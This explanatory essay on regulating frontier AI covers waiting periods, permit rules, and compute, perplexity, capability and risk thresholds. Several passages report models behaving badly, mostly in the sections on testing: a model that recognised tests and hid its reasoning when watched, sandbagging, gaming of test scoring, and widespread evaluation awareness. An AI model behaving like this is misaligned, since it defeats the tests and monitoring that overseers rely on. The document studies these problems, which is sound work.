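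Amodei also proposes that when a developer finishes a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, it should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. Safety research would be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, which "limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as Gupta quotes him in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Developers could still use older models for capabilities research during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

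Unlike the other gates, this one opens after a set time, regardless of what anyone has learned. An agency could extend the wait, but Amodei's outline does not specify what finding would justify an extension. A developer that did no testing during the 60 days would still comply. Anthropic currently waits 14 days, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

The clause would also have to define what counts as helping to build a successor. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But he worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will make all use of AI to improve AI look suspect, although researchers have used AI this way for years. If correcting a programmer's code counts as help, the wait would disrupt most of a developer's work. A company could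 avoid a rule limited to research without human involvement by having an employee approve each step.

### What happens when nobody can tell?

This clause matters most when tests are poor. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez describes the testing of an OpenAI model called Astra. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but no law required the company to withhold the model, and OpenAI released it.

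The model clause below shows what a law could have required. Its coverage is simplified from Anthropic's framework, and its definition of catastrophe comes from a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. The other figures are placeholders.

> 1. This section covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
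> 2. A model is above the threshold if, in tests set by the Agency, it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help.
> 3. The developer shall not use such a model in its own work, or give outsiders access to it, without a permit. It may test the model on computers not connected to an outside network.
> 4. To obtain a permit, the developer must show that its safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe from the model below 1 in 10,000 a year. A catastrophe is a cyberattack, by the model or with its help, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
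> 5. The Agency shall grant the permit if it is at least 95% confident that the risk is below this limit, and otherwise refuse it.
> 6. The Agency shall decide within 90 days, after hearing an evaluator whom the developer did not choose. The developer may appeal to a court.
> 7. The Agency shall review the tests in paragraph 2 every year.

Changing "refuse" to "grant" in paragraph 7 would produce a very different law. Suppose the Agency reviews 100 models, and the evidence is strong enough to show that 20 are below the risk limit and five are above it. Paragraph 7 decides the other 75. As the clause is written, the Agency refuses 80 models. With "grant", it refuses five. If 70 of the doubtful models are actually below the limit, refusing them all holds back 70 acceptable models, while granting them all lets through five that are too dangerous. If the tests become less reliable and settle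 only ten cases, paragraph 7 decides the other 90, and the risk limit in paragraph 4 has little effect.

The wording also affects whether developers have reason to pay for better tests, since an inconclusive test has the same effect as a pass under "grant". An agency with too few staff would block nearly everything under the first version and almost nothing under the second.

Paragraph 7 could instead provide for a limited permit. The Agency might let 100 named organisations use the model for six months through the developer's online service, and require the developer to run the tests most likely to settle the doubt. This works for a risk that grows with the number of users, but is less suitable for the risk that the model will escape its developer's control, because a single user may be enough for that to happen.

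Anthropic's framework is closer to the "grant" version. It offers governments several options for blocking dangerous models, none of which requires approval in advance. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. A developer can therefore lose the right to deploy further models for skipping the evaluation, but not because a thorough evaluation was inconclusive.

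The draft bill is narrower still. CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a catastrophe, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. A risk that nobody can estimate would probably not meet that test. As in the benzene case, the government would have to demonstrate the danger before it could block a model.

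Amodei's principles could support a law that puts the burden of proof on regulators or one that puts it on developers. Regulators could block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which suggests that they must first find such a risk. But a model above a capability threshold could not proceed without matching improvements in safety, which puts the burden on the developer.

### The critics

Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He responded to Amodei's essay by saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some employees of the leading developers agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill has little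 chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals. If he would still refuse, he is relying on the benefits and on his belief that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

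Other critics compare Anthropic's essays with its lobbying. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but the company's draft bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. After the November essay, he argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. The criticism of the draft is sound on the default, because a law that allows action only against imminent danger is not precautionary, even if it also requires testing and reporting.

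The opposite complaint is that such rules would protect the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that developers with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports both his argument and that of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who says laboratories should police themselves without a cartel. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would spare small companies, but only until they grew large enough to compete. Amodei also asks Congress to require much of what Anthropic already does, and a company that already has such a system gains when its rivals have to build one.

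The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of any lead. The wait would hurt whichever company was ahead, so Anthropic would benefit only while it was behind.

Le Pogam's other objection is that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic's June framework does address this, with options that would require an agency to go to court, to apply the same standard to equally capable models, or to act only on listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. The drawback of the last option is that officials worried about a model could not act until an evaluator had reported a significant risk. A law can reduce officials' discretion without giving up precaution if, like paragraph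 7 above, it fixes in advance what they must do when in doubt, though they would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports, but his main question is who would audit them and judge whether they are adequate. He also doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators would then profit less from leniency, but they would still need a standard to apply, and most of the proposals do not specify one.

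### Who may move the threshold?

A threshold can become too high or too low over time. Anthropic expects that developers may need less computation to train a dangerous model in future. If so, a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Better safeguards might justify a higher threshold, and OpenAI's limits would rise as confidence in safety grew.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could suggest a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval stops an official from changing the definition alone, whether to hurt developers or to please them, but it is slow. In June 2026, Amodei noted in *Policy on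 the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. At the time, he thought rules like those for aircraft were enough for now, but less than six months later he proposed blocking training runs.

Anthropic proposes that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. An agency can move faster than Congress, but developers can also lobby it every year to raise the threshold. A law could let the agency lower the threshold at once but require a vote in Congress to raise it.

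## What should the threshold measure?

How often a threshold has to move depends on what it measures. It could measure the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, particular dangerous abilities, or the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and ability a better one. But developers can work out the computation before training starts, whereas they can test abilities only once they have a model. To estimate risk, they also need facts about the world outside the laboratory.

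### Computation

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model reads, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Above that level, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

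In the United States, a 2023 executive order set the level at 10²⁶ and required developers above it to notify the government and report their security measures and test results. The government has since rescinded the order, but laws in California and New York use the same figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 on data that Anthropic published in December.

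A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in under seven months at the fastest. Officials can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then cover more and more developers. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by monitoring computation.

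Computation at run time further weakens training compute as a measure. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if extra computation at run time makes up the difference. None of the threshold laws surveyed in the paper imposes a duty based on run-time computation.

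*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training computation would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much computation at run time. But users help decide how long a model works on their problem, so a developer could not report a single figure before release.

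A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or by adapting an existing model (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Some developers stay below the threshold without trying to. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a rule that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would leave out some of the most capable models in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, 机器之心 reports. It would still need a lot of computation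 for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. A threshold on a company's total spending on computation would be harder to stay below than one on a single run.

### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed basing limits on perplexity, which measures the result of pretraining instead of the computation that went into it. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

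loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, so the perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

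Pachocki reported the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, held back from training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model given the mathematical problems, and would be about 50% for a model in the 0.70 to 0.68 range.

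OpenAI can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. Tests of particular skills eventually stop being informative, as most of those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had by the time of GPT-4, while loss has remained useful. A fall in loss might also be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI to a stated standard. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

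Pachocki concedes that scores from different developers are hard to compare. Anthropic's first Claude, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Developers use different test texts and divide them into tokens in different ways, but this looks fixable. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran one of its own models on OpenAI's test and got 0.819. Microsoft already divided text into tokens as OpenAI does. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which removes the difference in tokens, though everyone would still have to use the same text.

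Another problem is that nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. The floor is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. If it were 0.6 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove about an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits on loss might allow increasingly large leaps.

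Loss also has no direct connection to any task that people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be based on a guess that worrying abilities appear beyond it.

The most damaging concession is that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and made this the main objection. Kaplan set the losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of a finished model into one score. In the figures, which 机器之心 reports, losses are comparable only within one company:

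| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. o3's advantage came mostly from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that after such reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4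 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss would therefore have detected almost none of the company's progress.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or test on text formatted differently from the training text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than an inflated loss.

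A limit on pretraining alone might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Anthropic published automated test results for misaligned behaviour in four recent models, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better, and four models from one company are weak evidence in any case.

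But OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to use several measures, but they disagree about which should matter most. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and give more weight to tests of the finished model. Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss alone is inadequate, though Pachocki had not proposed one.

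### Dangerous capabilities

Neither loss nor an overall index shows whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. For that, a rule needs thresholds for particular abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them tripwires. If a model crosses one, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky offers six candidates, as a starting point for argument:

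- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for instance in votes changed per dollar;
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws;
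- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky chose these abilities by asking whether each had a plausible route to very large harm. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, because easy ones don't need an elaborate commitment. Finally, each ability had to be one that might arrive fairly soon and could be described concretely enough to guide a test.

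Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test of this kind that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. That would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as written questions about biology. If a model fails the easy test, it would almost certainly fail the hard one, and the developer can stop there. If it passes, the developer has learned much less, because knowing the answers is not the same as getting a novice through months of laboratory work. The developer then has to run something close to the limit eval or assume that the model has crossed the tripwire.

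The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot of room for judgment. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, referred to improvements that would "significantly increase the risk". Suppose a model raises a novice group's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The chance has doubled but risen by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a company could defend calling the increase either significant or insignificant. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

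Stricter-sounding rules have the same problem. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on red lines for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines red lines as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One prohibits systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and another covers autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Neither gives a number, so two honest testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line.

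The threshold for AI research is especially open to interpretation. If a model lets engineers write code twice as fast, and coding takes a third of their time, their work as a whole goes only 1.2 times as fast. One company could report that the model doubled coding speed and another that it sped up research by 20%, and both would be right. Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated R&D relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

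A developer that dislikes where a capability threshold falls can interpret its wording generously, test with little effort, or train the model to do badly on the test without removing the ability. Even careful testers may underestimate what a model can do.

### Risk

A risk threshold would avoid arguments about which abilities matter, because it limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a certain sum by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider this the most principled kind of threshold because it concerns the harm itself. A regulator can apply the same limit to deaths from cyberattacks and deaths from biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may be strict for one and lax for the other without anyone noticing. Developers remain free to find the cheapest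 safeguards that meet the limit. And since the regulator sets it in advance, a company cannot wait to see the estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

But nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the worst ones would be rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who wants to do harm. Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as obtaining the materials and releasing the weapon, so that no assessor can steer the final figure.

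Even the baseline for measuring risk is open to dispute. If a company measures only the risk that its model adds to what rivals' models already allow, it can justify nearly anything by pointing to a reckless competitor, and the competitor can do the same.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The regulator or company first chooses an acceptable level of risk. It then traces how a model could cause the harm and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high. Testers then only need to find out whether a model has reached that threshold.

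Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic. If ten groups a year would try, the model can add at most about 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. If a thousand groups would try, it can add at most about 1 in 10 million. So the right capability threshold depends on how many groups would try. Intelligence agencies may know something about that number, but developers probably do not.

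A threshold derived this way is only as good as the risk estimates behind it, as Koessler and colleagues accept. They want these estimates to inform the capability threshold alongside expert judgment, but not to determine it. Making the estimates beforehand still helps, because other people can criticise them before any particular model is at stake and while the company is not yet waiting to release a finished product.

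### What experts think

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about all these options in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, most from the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

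The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They agreed that capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards (1.21), and wanted several types of threshold with different purposes (1.13).

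Their answers varied most on whether any threshold should be based on computation, with an average of only 0.28. Most agreed that computation should not be used alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). People in the private sector leaned slightly against using it even to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). They disagreed nearly as much about whether a capability threshold should decide when development pauses. The average was exactly zero for a strict rule that a model above a risk threshold may not be released.

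These answers are suggestive at best. The survey didn't include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have led respondents to assume that they were. It also took place just as the first reasoning models appeared, before most of the evidence that compute was becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Support for compute thresholds might well be weaker now.

### Combining the measures

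Koessler and colleagues would use computation as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and capability as the main trigger for extra safeguards. The filter can be crude if it errs toward testing too many models. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, and ten of them are dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. A filter that sends 100 models for testing, including all ten, causes 90 unnecessary rounds of tests. A stricter filter that sends only 30 avoids 70 rounds, but if it leaves out two of the dangerous models, no later test will find them. The compute threshold should therefore be low, and crossing it should require little of a developer beyond the tests.

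Even a low computation threshold will miss models that gain most of their ability in other ways. A rule could also require testing if a model's loss was below a certain level, or if its developer spent heavily on AI research. A developer could then avoid the tests only by meeting none of these criteria. Under Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, a company is exempt if it stays below either the computation limit or the financial one.

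The filter would operate before or during training, and the trigger would depend on tests of the finished model, repeated whenever further training or better tools made it more capable. Kaplan would add tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and track how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

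Loss and the capability index could also be part of the trigger. Specific tests cover only abilities that somebody thought of in advance, and Pachocki worries about the others. If a model's loss or overall score was far better than its predecessor's, the rule could require the developer to run the most demanding tests and give outside evaluators time to look for new abilities, even if the model had crossed no tripwire. A large jump would be a good reason not to rely on tests designed for a weaker model, though it would not establish that the new model was dangerous.

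## Can anyone tell when a model has crossed the threshold?

Completing a dangerous task in a fair test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, while a developer needs an upper bound to show that its model is still below a threshold.

### Why tests underestimate models

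Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, takes a lot of work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results. They try it on a small practice set of tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it best, and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the main tests, with six attempts at each task, and check whether the model had enough tokens. Testers who skip these steps may record a failure caused only by a broken tool or too few tokens. For dangerous abilities, they also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do.

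Even careful testers can only use the tools and prompts that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, studied improvements to finished models, such as better prompts and access to tools. Most raised test scores as much as using five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using twenty times. A model can therefore be below a threshold at release and above it a year later with the same weights.

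A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, it might do so because somebody instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. It had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

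In December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. But when the second team trained the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models recovered their full performance. Testers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging even if they can't detect it, provided they know the correct answer and the developer lets them train the model.

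Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR has people review suspicious runs. This review can prevent false alarms, but it doesn't help with the more dangerous error of missing an ability the model has.

### When models pass nearly everything

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability on a scale with no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that took between a few seconds and many hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

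*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

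To find *h*, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but acknowledged that the newest models still failed relatively few of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had set its threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, METR could not have said whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

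The estimate was also fragile. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Estimates also depended on statistical choices. Correcting a mistake described in METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older models.

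The next large jump took models beyond the range METR could reliably measure. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR then added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

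Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to take weeks away from their jobs to participate.

METR published a new version of its task set on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

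One of METR's new tasks asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automating AI research probably requires this kind of judgment, so a long time horizon on tasks that a program can score does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold for AI research.

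The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a different objection about the Mythos Preview result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's existing tasks still leave plenty of room if testers demand 80% or 95%. This is a good point about replacing programmers, who have to be reliable, but it is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who fails to break into a network can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time.

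Real attempts are not independent, however. On tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success per attempt on the mixed tasks, allowing five attempts would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to about 66%. A cybersecurity threshold should therefore specify how many attempts the testers allow.

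### Proxy tasks

The time horizon at least measures work that people want done. Testers can't ethically run the real task for biological weapons, so everyone relies on substitutes. The cheapest are written questions, on which models do very well, but a novice in a laboratory can make mistakes that no written answer covers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of harmless tasks in a real laboratory, such as growing cells, that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

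AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For instance, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

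This is much better evidence than a written test, and it suggests that models which did well on biology questions in mid-2025 gave novices only modest practical help. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a large effect. Four people in the AI group finished. If ten had, that would have been twice as many as in the other group, and the difference still would not have been statistically significant. The interval also reaches 2.6, so it does not rule out the kind of increase a capability threshold is meant to detect.

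The result also applies only to the models that existed in mid-2025 and to people with the skills those novices had. By the time the researchers published in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, while a developer may release several models in a year. Regulators could use such trials to learn how well cheaper tests predict practical help, and then apply them to each new model. They would still have to repeat the trials regularly, because a written test that overestimated practical help in 2025 might not do so for a model that can watch novices work and correct their mistakes.

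In a common software test, models repair faults in real programs, and other programs check the repairs. METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain the repaired programs would have rejected about half of the passing repairs METR showed them. A developer that relied on the automatic score would have overestimated how useful its model was.

Experiments with real workers can instead underestimate how much AI helps, because the more useful a model becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it for comparison. METR has measured how AI affects programmers' speed by randomly choosing the tasks on which they may use it. As AI improved, some programmers stopped taking part or withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In February 2026, METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that its study probably lacked the most active users of AI.

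### Models that recognise a test

Better tasks don't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives its user when it has the chance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

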